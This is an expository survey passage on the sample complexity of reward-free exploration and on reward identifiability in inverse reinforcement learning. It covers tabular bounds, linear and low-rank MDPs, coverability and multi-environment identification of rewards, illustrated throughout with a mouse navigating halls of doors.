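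The doors in this building behave the same way at every step, but the upper bounds allow transition probabilities to vary from step to step, and the best of them grows as H³. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that theorists widely expected the lower bound to rise to H³ as well when the probabilities can vary. Ridel and Cohen proved in 2026 that it does.

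This proof makes two changes to the building. The mouse can wait at the entrance for as long as it likes, and the doors of each hall have a new set of favoured rooms at every step. The reward gives 1 for each step of waiting up to a certain time, and then 1 for reaching a certain hall as soon as possible. If the mouse leaves at any other time, it loses at least 1 in reward, so a good policy has to arrive at a particular hall at a particular step. In each episode the mouse sees one hall at one step, and learns nothing about how the same doors behave at other steps. The designer can choose any of about H/4 departure times, so the mouse faces about H/4 separate copies of the earlier problem. Each copy takes S²AH²/ε² episodes, so the total is of order S²AH³/ε².

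RF-Express matches this bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can improve on its dependence on S, A, H or ε by more than a logarithmic factor.

The powers of H partly reflect the scale of the rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a lower bound of order SA(S + log(1/p))/ε², where p is the probability of failure, for episodes whose total reward is at most 1 and whose transitions don't vary by step. This bound contains no power of H. Allowing a reward of up to 1 at every step makes the same ε stricter by a factor of H, which multiplies the bound by H². The S² term appears on both scales.

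### What a shorter list of rewards saves

An agent that knows its reward from the start needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. Steier describes this as the sharpest bound known in any setting of reinforcement learning, with matching upper and lower limits. Li and colleagues proved that the same order is enough to handle every reward on a list the agent doesn't see while exploring, provided that the list's length is at most a fixed power of S, A and H. For small enough ε, then, exploring without knowing the rewards takes almost no extra episodes, and the extra factor of S arises entirely because the agent must be ready for *any* reward.

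In the hall, the chance that sampling noise misleads the planner about one reward chosen without looking at the data falls exponentially with the number of tries. With N such rewards, the chance that at least one misleads the planner is at most N times as large. The mouse can make up for this with extra tries in proportion to log N, up to the limit of about e^S rewards.

The number of episodes needed stops growing there because very similar rewards have the same good policies. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) make this argument explicitly in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They round each of the SAH numbers in a reward function to one of k levels, with k large enough that rounding hardly affects any policy's value. This leaves k^(SAH) rewards, and the logarithm of that number is SAH·log k. Their bound for N rewards then becomes a bound for all rewards, of order S²A²H⁶/ε².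 It is looser than the bound for RF-Express because it counts every rounded reward function, while the planner only needs good predictions of the values of the S possible next states.

Most of the rewards on this list follow no pattern. Far fewer have short descriptions, like "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner". If a designer promised that the eventual reward could be described in 1,000 bits, there would be about 2^1000 possibilities, with a natural logarithm of about 700. The single-reward figure would then grow by a factor of roughly 700 instead of S. This wouldn't reduce the number of episodes needed in an environment with 100 states, but it would reduce it greatly in one with a million.

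### Rewards seen only as samples

Zhang and colleagues also study a harder problem, in which the planner gets noisy samples of the rewards instead of a reward function. Each visit in the record comes with one sample for each of N tasks. A recommendation system's logs, for example, contain clicks and viewing times but not how likely each user was to click. The paper's algorithm, UCBZero, explores for about SAH⁵·log N/ε² episodes without any reward and then solves all N tasks.

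They prove that the factor of log N is unavoidable here. In their example, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The agent knows this, so it only has to learn which of A actions is best at each state and step. The best action is rewarded only slightly more often than the others. With enough tasks, a worse action will by chance have been rewarded more often in some of them. Guarding against this in all N tasks takes at least on the order of SAH²·log N/ε² episodes.

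When rewards must be learned from samples, rather than given as complete functions, no fixed number of episodes is enough for every N. All tasks share the same transitions, which involve about S unknown probabilities for each state and action. But each new task adds an unknown average reward for each state and action, and data about one task's rewards don't help with another's. Jin and colleagues remark that good exploration also provides enough experience to learn the reward, which is right for one reward but not for an unlimited number of them.

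Zhang and colleagues leave open whether log N is also unavoidable when the planner gets the rewards in full. The hall of doors suggests it is, at least up to about e^S rewards, because the decoding argument needs only about A²M² rewards per hall to force the mouse to collect information in proportion to log M.

The table gives the number of episodes for each kind of task, leaving out constants and most logarithms. Transitions may vary by step.

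| What the agent must prepare for | Necessary in the worst case | Proved to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | SAH³/ε² | SAH³/ε² |
| A list of moderate length, given in full after exploration | SAH³/ε² | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
| N rewards, seen only as samples | SAH²·log N/ε² | SAH⁵·log N/ε² |
| Any reward, given in full after exploration | S²AH³/ε² | S²AH³/ε² |
| Any number of rewards, seen only as samples | No number is enough | – |

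### From a hundred states to a million

Take an environment with four actions and 20 steps, and let ε be 0.2, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward. With 100 states, the formula for one known reward gives about 8 × 10⁷ episodes, and the formula for any reward gives about 8 × 10⁹. With a million states, the figures are 8 × 10¹¹ and 8 × 10¹⁷. A simulator running a million episodes per second would take about nine days to finish 8 × 10¹¹ episodes and about 25,000 years to finish 8 × 10¹⁷.

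A small environment can have nearly a million states. The open 11-by-11 maze would have about 929,000 if it also had six gates that could each be open or shut.

These figures leave out constants, which make the guarantee for RF-Express far larger and the lower bound smaller. With four actions and the candidate lists that Jin and colleagues use, their proof gives a positive number of episodes only once there are about 8,000 states. With a million states, the tree is so deep that the proof works only for episodes of at least 36 steps. The figures for any reward are therefore not proved minimums for these particular environments. They show how fast the number of episodes needed grows, with 10,000 times as many states requiring 100 million times as many episodes.

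For a limited list of rewards, the main term is the same as for one known reward, but at this accuracy it is misleading. The second term in Ridel and Cohen's bound, S²AH⁴/ε, is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(SH). With 100 states, the second term is about 3 × 10¹⁰ episodes, more than the 8 × 10⁹ for preparing for every reward. The earlier method of Li and colleagues reaches its best rate in this example only if ε is around a trillionth or less. With a million states, the lowest of these bounds for a short list is UCBZero's, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ times log N. In theory, then, a short list reduces the number of episodes by a factor of S, but at ordinary levels of accuracy nobody has proved that an agent can achieve the full reduction without using the list while it explores.

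### Easier environments

A lower bound of this kind shows that every algorithm does badly in some environments, not that any particular environment is hard. The building with its halls and rooms is unusual because every door can lead to half of all the states, with almost equal probabilities. In a maze, a step usually leads to one cell, or perhaps to one of two if the floor is slippery. That leaves almost nothing to decode, so the decoding argument no longer gives the factor of S that comes from the number of possible next states.

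In the extreme case, each action in each state always has the same result. If the agent knows this in advance and always starts in the same place, it can plan a route to an untried action in every episode, and one try is enough to learn what that action does. After at most S × A episodes, it knows the result of every action it can reach and can plan exactly for any reward. With 100 states and four actions, it needs at most 400 episodes instead of 8 billion.

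An algorithm doesn't get this saving automatically. The confidence terms in RF-UCRL and RF-Express grow with S even when every action has only one possible result, because that fact isn't part of either algorithm's input.

Steier describes a different way that agents with a single reward can need fewer episodes. Some bounds depend on the gaps in value between the best action and the others, and these bounds can be far below the worst case when the best policy is clearly better than the alternatives. The gaps depend on the reward as well as the environment, so an agent that must be ready for any reward can't rely on them. A later reward may make almost any two actions nearly equal. The agent can instead hope to exploit a simple pattern in the transitions, because that stays the same whatever the reward is.

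## Proofs for environments with too many states to visit

The simplest structure to exploit is linear. Each state-action pair is described by a short list of d numbers, called features, and what happens next depends only on those numbers. The agent then has to learn about d features instead of S states, so the bounds don't depend on the number of states, even if it is infinite.

### Doors that are mixtures of other doors

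Suppose a mouse enters a hall with a million doors, and each door has a sign with two numbers that add up to 1. A door marked (1, 0) is an attic door and one marked (0, 1) is a cellar door. A door marked (0.7, 0.3) behaves like an attic door 70% of the time and like a cellar door otherwise. The mouse can read the signs, but it doesn't know which rooms attic doors and cellar doors lead to. Once it has tried both kinds often enough, it can predict what will happen at any door, including those it has never opened.

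An environment with this structure is a linear MDP. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, use this definition:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Here φ(s, a) is the list of features, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The agent knows φ but not μ or θ, which may differ from step to step. Any environment with finitely many states and actions fits the definition if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then d = SA, so there are as many features as pairs.

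If the doors lead to a million different rooms, μ contains two million unknown numbers, but the agent can plan without learning them all. It needs the average value V of the next state, which is φ(s, a) · w, where w is the sum of μ(s′)V(s′) over all next states. The vector w has only d numbers, which the agent can estimate by least-squares regression.

The data must therefore cover every direction in which the features can point, no matter which states provide them. The agent tracks this coverage with a d-by-d matrix Λ, which starts as the identity matrix and grows by φφᵀ with each visit. Its uncertainty about a state and action is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). When every state-action pair has its own feature, this equals 1/√(n + 1) after n visits to that pair, which is almost RF-UCRL's bonus.

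After the mouse has tried attic doors 100 times and cellar doors 100 times, its uncertainty about a (0.7, 0.3) door has fallen from 0.76 to 0.08, even if it has never opened one. If it instead opens 200 different doors that are all marked (0.5, 0.5), its uncertainty about attic doors falls only from 1 to 0.71, and opening more of these doors will hardly reduce it further. All 200 doors cover the same direction, so the mouse can't tell which rooms belong to the attic and which to the cellar.

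### Exploring in every direction

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) used this uncertainty to guide exploration in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Before each episode, the agent sets a reward proportional to its current uncertainty and plans for that reward by regression. Its visits then reduce the uncertainty. After K episodes, no policy can collect more than about √(d³H⁴/K) of this exploration reward, and the regret for any later linear reward is at most about H times that amount. Bringing the regret down to ε therefore takes on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of S and A.

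Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced the main term to d²H⁵/ε². Their algorithm sorts feature directions into groups by how hard they are to reach, so that no policy reaches group i with probability above 2/2^i. Errors in a rarely reached group have little effect, so the agent can accept uncertainty there that grows as 2^i. Each visit to group i takes about 2^i episodes, but the agent needs only 1/4^i as many visits, so the harder groups take fewer episodes in total.

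Their bound also has a second term, d^4.5·H⁶/ε, which is smaller than the main term only if ε is below about 1/(d^2.5·H). With 100 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, the main term is 8 × 10¹¹ episodes and the second is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The older bound gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵, so it is still better at this accuracy. For comparison, the tabular formula gave 8 × 10¹⁷ for a million states.

### Why knowing the reward stops helping

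In a tabular environment, preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning one known reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that linear MDPs have no such gap, apart from powers of H. An agent needs at least on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes even if it knows the reward from the start.

Their proof starts from a problem with a single choice. An action is any list φ of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, and it wins with probability 1/2 + φ · θ. The numbers in θ all have the same known size but unknown signs, so the agent knows that winning is good but has to find out which actions are likely to win. The best action matches every sign. If it wins with probability about 1/2 + ε, each number in θ has a size of about ε/√d. Detecting one sign then takes about d/ε² tries, and detecting all d takes about d²/ε². Testing many signs in the same try doesn't help, because each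 then has less weight in the action.

One factor of d comes from covering d directions and the other from preparing for every linear reward at once, like the two factors of S in the tabular bound. In a tabular environment, knowing the reward removes the second factor. In a linear MDP with an unlimited choice of actions, even a single known reward can require the agent to learn all d numbers accurately, so the second factor remains and the gap between reward-free exploration and learning with a known reward closes.

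The right power of H is still unknown, and Wagenmaker and colleagues expect that both bounds can be improved. More generally, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. They see the tabular limits as a first step towards understanding larger environments.

### When only the values are linear

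In a linear MDP, the features have to describe where every action leads. A weaker assumption is that the optimal Q-function, the highest total reward the agent can still get after taking an action, is linear in the features. Such features would be easier to find because they only have to describe how good each action is. Wang and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough for reward-free exploration, because the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H.

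In their example, adapted here for the mouse, a corridor forks at every step until there are 2^(H−2) doors. One door leads to a special room, and all the others lead to an ordinary one. The special room has two levers, only one of which leads to the prize. Nothing in the building is random. The feature vectors of different doors are nearly perpendicular, which requires a number of features that grows only as a power of H. A linear function can therefore give a value of 0.5 to the path to the prize and at most 0.01 to everything else.

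An agent that plays 2^H/100 episodes, or about 10¹³ when H = 50, has at most a 4% chance of finding the special room. When the reward arrives, it may reveal the route to the room but not which lever to pull, so an agent that hasn't found the room has to guess.

The same kind of environment is exponentially easier if the agent sees the reward while exploring. It is also exponentially easier with a simulator that can start from any state, because the agent can go straight to the special room and try both levers. In a linear MDP, the special door couldn't stay hidden, because it would need features that no combination of the other doors' features could produce. It would therefore stand out once the agent had covered the other directions.

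*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) uses an assumption between these two. Linear Bellman completeness means that planning one step backwards from any linear value function always gives another linear function. Working one step at a time, the algorithm first builds a policy cover, a small set of policies that together reach everything worth reaching. It selects a few directions such that every other reachable direction is a combination of them with weights between −1 and 1. The proof treats states that are almost out of reach as if they ended the episode. Since rewards aren't negative, this never overestimates a policy's value.

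### When the agent has to learn the features

Usually nobody can give the agent a correct list of features. A low-rank MDP has the same formula for transitions as a linear MDP, but the agent doesn't know the features φ. It has a class of candidates, such as the possible settings of a neural network, and the proofs assume that a correct one is among them. The agent needs features to see which directions it hasn't covered, but it also needs broad data to find those features.

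Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, alternate between fitting features to the data and exploring without a reward. Their algorithms were the first for this problem that didn't have to model the full transitions. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) also avoids learning μ, and builds a policy cover that works for any later reward. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) points out that earlier results guaranteed accurate predictions of the next state but not accurate features.

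Computation is a further obstacle. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) measures it in calls to a standard supervised-learning routine. Evaluating one given policy in a low-rank MDP takes few calls. For two harder tasks, the best known bounds require an accuracy that tightens exponentially as episodes get longer, and one of them also requires a number of calls exponential in d².

Another approach replaces the short list of features with a kernel, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are and can describe many nonlinear patterns. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for a broad class of kernels. The paper first assumes the agent can sample any state and action from a simulator. Without the simulator, the agent needs H times as many samples.

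### Coverability

The number of features is one measure of how hard an environment is to cover. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines a more general measure called coverability, which is the smallest coverage ratio that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed with perfect knowledge of the environment.

For each step, Xie and colleagues add up the highest occupancy that any policy can achieve at each state and action. They prove that coverability also equals the largest of these sums. At a given step, data that visit each state and action in proportion to its highest occupancy achieve a ratio equal to the sum. No distribution can achieve a smaller ratio, because its probabilities would have to add up to more than 1.

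For the mouse with two doors, the highest occupancy at step 2 is 1 for each of the two actions in the corner room and 0.8 for each of the two in the pantry. Coverability is the sum of these four values, 3.6. If the mouse chooses the right door five times out of nine and acts at random in the rooms, the highest occupancy of each action is 3.6 times its occupancy under this policy.

Suppose each room has a picture on the wall, chosen at random from a million. Step 2 then has two million states, but coverability is still 3.6, because no policy can make a particular picture appear more often. Xie and colleagues prove that adding details the agent can't influence never increases coverability, even if those details change during the episode, like the weather outside a window.

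In the open 11-by-11 maze, the position of the cheese is such a detail, as long as it doesn't affect how the mouse moves. The maze has 14,520 states with four actions each, but its coverability is at most 121 × 4 = 484. The same limit holds if the cheese is in the corner in every level, so low coverability isn't evidence that the goal and the proxy ever disagree in training.

Several guarantees use coverability in place of the number of states. Xie and colleagues study GOLF, an algorithm that works with a class of candidate value functions. In the reward-free version, the agent sets every reward to zero, so the true value of every state is zero. Among the candidates that still fit the data, the agent picks the one that predicts the most reward and follows its policy. The prediction must be wrong somewhere along the way, so the episode provides evidence against it. If the total reward in an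 episode is at most 1, then, ignoring some logarithms, this takes about H²C·log N/ε² episodes, where C is the coverability and N is the number of candidates. For the maze with 20 steps and ε = 0.01, that is about 2 × 10⁹ times log N.

The class must be complete and rich enough for whatever value functions the planner uses later. The designer must therefore choose it before exploration begins, without knowing which reward it will have to suit.

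In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024) gave the first computationally efficient algorithms for environments with low coverability. They average the coverage ratio over the states that a policy visits, instead of taking its largest value. Their algorithm CODEX repeatedly estimates a model of the environment, finds a mixture of policies that covers the estimated model, and uses the mixture to collect more data. It works for low-rank MDPs, where coverability is at most dA, and for block MDPs, where a small number of hidden states produce a huge variety of observations, such as the screen images of a video game.

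CODEX needs about H⁸C³·log M/ε⁴ episodes, where M is the number of candidate models and ε controls how rare a state must be before the algorithm can ignore it. With 20 steps and ε = 0.2, this is about 2 × 10²¹ times log M for the maze. The tabular formula gives a smaller figure, about 2 × 10¹⁴, even though it contains S and the CODEX bound doesn't, but ε has a different meaning there.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent with a set of candidate policies, but no candidate value functions or models, can't in general take advantage of low coverability, even with access to a simulator. The hard example is a combination lock, which opens only after the right sequence of actions. The lock has few hidden states, but the agent sees varied observations at each stage and doesn't know which ones come from the same state.

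### Two rooms with the same features

The theorems for linear MDPs guarantee near-optimal policies for rewards that are linear in the features. Suppose a building has two pantries, one with real cheese and one with plastic cheese. The mouse can do the same things in both, with the same results, so both have the features (1, 0). The intended reward is 1 in the pantry with real cheese and 0 in the other. No linear reward can express this, because φ · θ is the same number in both pantries.

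If the mouse visits the real cheese 1,000 times and never visits the plastic cheese, its uncertainty about both rooms is about 0.03, because Λ depends only on the features and the two rooms have the same features. By this measure the data cover the plastic cheese, even though the mouse has never seen it. A linear reward fitted to these visits is about 1 in both rooms, so the mouse has no reason to prefer the door to the real cheese. More visits don't help, because the fitted reward is always the same in both rooms. If the mouse visits both equally often, for example, the fitted reward is about 0.5 in each.

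This restriction applies when the agent has to learn the reward from the states it visits, as it does in ordinary training. Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that their method can also handle nonlinear rewards if the planner can look up the reward for every state, action and step. The method then needs the features only to predict where actions lead. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) also does not require linear rewards. It studies linear mixture MDPs, where the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known models with unknown weights, and proves that preparing for any reward takes at least on the order of H²d/ε² episodes.

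A designer could add a feature that marks plastic cheese, which would increase d by one, but would have to know in advance that the difference matters. Learning the features from transitions doesn't solve the problem either, because in a low-rank MDP the features only have to predict the next state. Two rooms can therefore have the same features if every action leads to the same places from both.

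Xie and colleagues make a similar restriction in their analysis of irrelevant details, where they assume that the reward depends only on the part of the state that the agent's actions can influence. In the maze, this would allow a reward for reaching the corner but exclude one for reaching the cheese, since the mouse can't move the cheese. Their main theorem doesn't need this assumption, but for the cheese reward, its candidate value functions would have to take the cheese's position into account.

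### What a designer can check

Steier warns that arbitrary features from a deep network, such as the numbers its last hidden layer computes for each state, violate the theorems' assumptions and can give misleading confidence. The survey suggests testing the features by collecting data with a random policy, fitting value functions to the features by regression, and checking on held-out data whether the predicted value at each step matches the reward plus the predicted value at the next. If the mismatch grows with the horizon, the features are inadequate. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a random policy may never reach the states where the features fail.

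Completeness is harder to test because it concerns every function in the class, and Steier says it can rarely be checked in practice. Xie and colleagues say it is unclear how to construct a class that is complete for every environment with irrelevant details. They call their result a "luckiness" guarantee because it holds if the class happens to be complete. CODEX requires a class of models that contains the true environment. These models can be neural networks, but held-out data can only show that a network is wrong, not that it would be right in places the agent has never visited. Coverability depends on the best that any policy could do at reaching each state, so a designer can realistically bound it only when the environment's hidden structure is known, as in a simulator the designer built.

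The coverage of a given set of features is easy to measure. A designer can compute Λ from the training data, then use it to compute the uncertainty for any new state. Steier recommends a closely related quantity, the ridge leverage score, as an estimate of coverage.

The designer can also easily run two states through the network and compare their features. The features will rarely be identical, but the difference may be too small for a linear reward to give the two states very different values. The theorems limit the length of θ to √d, so if the features of two states differ by 0.01, their rewards can differ by at most 0.01·√d. A linear reward could then be 1 in one state and 0 in the other only with at least 10,000 features. The designer can make this comparison only for pairs of states that somebody has thought of.

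## Proofs about which rewards can be told apart

We can tell two rewards apart by comparing their labels, which are the values the agent observes at the states and actions it visits. We can also compare the behaviour they make optimal, by looking for a policy that is best for one reward but not for the other. Two rewards can differ in most of their labels and still make exactly the same behaviour optimal.

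### Four rewards for one mouse

The mouse with two doors is an example of this. It reaches the pantry with probability 0.8 through the right door and never through the left. The table gives the labels for four rewards and the values of always choosing the left door and always choosing the right.

| Reward | Label: left door | Label: right door | Label: pantry | Label: corner room | Value of always left | Value of always right |
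|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cheese, halved | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheese, halved, plus 0.5 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Cheese, shaped | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The right door is best in every row. Halving the reward halves every policy's value. An episode has two steps, so adding 0.5 to every label adds 1 to every policy's value.

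The last row uses potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, here 1 for the hall, 1 for the corner room and 0 for the pantry. Each label then goes up by the potential of the current state and down by the expected potential of the next state, which is zero once the episode ends. For the right door, this adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. On average, the potential added at step 2 cancels the potential subtracted at step 1, so only the hall's potential remains and every policy's expected return rises by exactly 1.

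Every policy has the same regret under the shaped reward as under the cheese reward, even though the shaped reward has the same label in both rooms, so that finding cheese adds nothing, and the mouse gets 0.8 for trying the right door. Confusing the two is therefore harmless in this building, even for a mouse that is only ε-optimal. Confusing the cheese reward with the halved one is nearly as harmless, but a regret of 0.1 under the halved reward is a regret of 0.2 under the original.

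Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the best policies. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling by a positive factor and adding a constant, may make a bad policy optimal without further assumptions about the environment. Their version of shaping rewards the agent according to the state it actually reaches, so it works in every environment. The version in the table uses the expected next state, which depends on how this building's doors behave. Suppose a builder swaps the passages, so that the left door always leads to the pantry and the right door to the corner room. The labels in the last row still give the right door 1.8 and the left door 1, so the mouse goes right and never gets any cheese.

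### What one environment leaves open

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent, usually called the expert, and looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. In the first building, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to try the right door behave identically, so an observer can't tell which one it is watching, no matter how long it watches.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly how much about the reward remains undetermined when an expert is observed in only one environment. They assume an entropy-regularized expert, which receives a bonus for randomness, scaled by a parameter λ, on top of its reward. This expert takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. With λ = 0.4, for example, a mouse that wants cheese chooses the right door in about 88% of episodes.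 The randomness makes the expert more informative, because its choices show how much it prefers one action to another.

Even so, the observer can pick any number v(s) for each state and find a reward that explains the expert's policy π perfectly:

r(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·v(s′)

Here γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The numbers v(s) are the values of the states under the reward r. Counting unknowns gives the same result. A reward has SA numbers, but the policy supplies only S(A − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves S numbers free. For the mouse, the reward has six numbers and the policy supplies three.

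*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to episodes of fixed length and very general state spaces. For a fixed environment and starting distribution, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by shaping, apart from changes at states and actions the expert never visits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity comes from the model and not from any particular estimator, since the data would look the same under either reward.

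An ordinary optimal expert reveals less, because it shows only which action is best. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the expert does.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes to a reward that can't be detected from a source of data with the changes that don't affect a task. If no undetectable change affects the task, the data are good enough for it. The mouse's behaviour in the first building is good enough for planning there, but not for planning after the builder has swapped the passages.

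### An experimenter who can rebuild the maze

An observer who can change the environment can learn much more about the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose how actions lead from state to state and then watch what the expert does. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the expert is optimal in the ordinary sense. They prove that two such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment only if one is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but they consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Shaping adds no further ambiguity, because the original and shaped rewards have different optimal policies in some environment.

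Their method for finding the reward has two stages.

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar series of experiments finds the worst.
2. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. By adjusting α, the observer finds the point at which the expert is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty, for all the states at once.

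The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the accuracy. The open 11-by-11 maze has 14,520 states, so finding the best state would take about 14 experiments, finding the worst another 14, and measuring every reward to within 0.01 another 7. But each of these 35 experiments reveals the expert's choice in every state, which in practice could require watching a great many episodes. The experiments also require a maze in which the mouse can jump between arbitrary states.

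Amin and Singh call this unrealistic, and also study an observer with a limited set of environments, such as a grid in which it can only build walls. In one example, an expert always takes the shortest path to a square x. The expert may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. The observer can add walls to tell which explanation is right. If the expert goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y must be rewarding too, and the distances at which the expert switches from x to y show roughly how the two rewards compare.

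They also tested their approach on 10-by-10 grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred reward at any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible worked better. This greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to rule out nearly as many rewards as the best possible series of experiments could guarantee.

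### When two buildings are enough

Cao and colleagues show that an observer often needs only two environments if the expert is entropy-regularized. Suppose the mouse moves to a second building, identical to the first except that the right door leads to the pantry with probability 0.5. In either building, how often the mouse chooses each door reveals how much more the right door is worth to it. Call this difference D, and let q be the probability of getting into the pantry. Then

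D = [r(right) − r(left)] + q·[v(pantry) − v(corner)]

In the first building, D is 0.8 for both the cheese reward and the shaped reward. In the second, it is 0.5 for the cheese reward and still 0.8 for the shaped one. With λ = 0.4, a mouse that wants cheese chooses the right door in 78% of episodes in the second building, and a mouse with the shaped reward still does so in 88%.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that v(pantry) − v(corner) is the change in D divided by 0.3. If the second building's probability were 0.79 instead of 0.5, the observer would divide by 0.01, so any error in measuring D would be multiplied by 100. Cao and colleagues warn that two environments that differ enough in principle can still be too similar in practice.

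For larger environments with S states and A actions, the same comparison gives SA equations for 2S unknown values, one for each state in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the equations determine these values up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that an observer can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix, which must be 2S − 1. In a test grid of 100 squares, a move went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one version and 0.2 in the other, and this difference was enough to recover the reward. Two experts in the same grid with different discount factors also sufficed, because they weigh immediate and future rewards differently.

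A single environment is sometimes enough. Cao and colleagues prove that if the reward function is the same at every step and episodes have a fixed length, changes in the expert's behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. The observer must know any reward given at the end, and the available actions must have sufficiently varied effects.

All these results depend on the expert being random in a known way. A mouse that always acted optimally would choose the right door in both buildings with either reward, so the second building would reveal nothing. To tell the rewards apart, the observer would need a building where each reward makes a different door optimal, such as the one with the swapped passages. Rolland and colleagues show that the randomness can come from a broader class of bonuses than entropy, but they acknowledge that people don't follow such an idealized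 model.

The choice of environments also matters when a teacher provides other kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same types of square in different layouts. Teaching in the first grid produces a reward that works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves several rewards possible, even with unlimited feedback, and some of them fail in the first grid.

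### Things the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify the reward, even up to a constant, if the state includes an exogenous variable. Such a variable's next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions. The result holds however many experts and environments the observer sees, even if the variable affects everything else in each environment and behaves differently from one environment to the next.

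Suppose the mouse gets an extra 0.3 whenever it rains on its building. The mouse can't affect the weather, so the bonus adds the same amount to the value of every policy. This changes the labels but not the mouse's choices. The same is true in a wetter climate, as long as the mouse still can't affect the weather.

The position of the cheese in a maze is also exogenous, since the mouse can't move it. An observer could therefore never detect a bonus for being in a maze with cheese on the left. The reward for reaching the cheese also depends on where the mouse is, so the mouse's behaviour can reveal it, provided the observer sees mazes with the cheese in different places.

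An observer who can't identify a reward may still learn enough to predict what the expert would do elsewhere. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for this, again based on the ranks of matrices. A reward inferred from some environments is guaranteed to work in a new one if and only if watching an expert there wouldn't narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid where the wind pushes the agent one square in a random direction. After they observed four experts, each under a different distribution of winds, observing more experts didn't narrow down the reward further. The inferred reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new distribution of winds.

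Restricting the possible rewards can also help identify the reward. In a model of a firm's investments, full identification required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. An observer who knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment) could still recover the weights exactly.

### Exploring to infer a reward

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the environment works. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies an agent that has to learn this by exploring. In each state it visits, the agent also sees what an expert would do. In the paper's example, four paths lead to different objects, including a carrot and a treasure. An expert that prefers the treasure may still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The agent can't interpret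 the recommendation until it has explored the paths.

The AceIRL algorithm estimates the feasible set, which contains every reward that would make the expert's policy optimal, including all shaped versions of the true reward, instead of trying to find the one true reward. Its simplest form explores almost exactly as RF-UCRL does, by going where its error could be largest, and takes on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards between 0 and 1. The full version also plans ahead to reduce future uncertainty and ignores policies that are unlikely to be optimal for the expert's reward.

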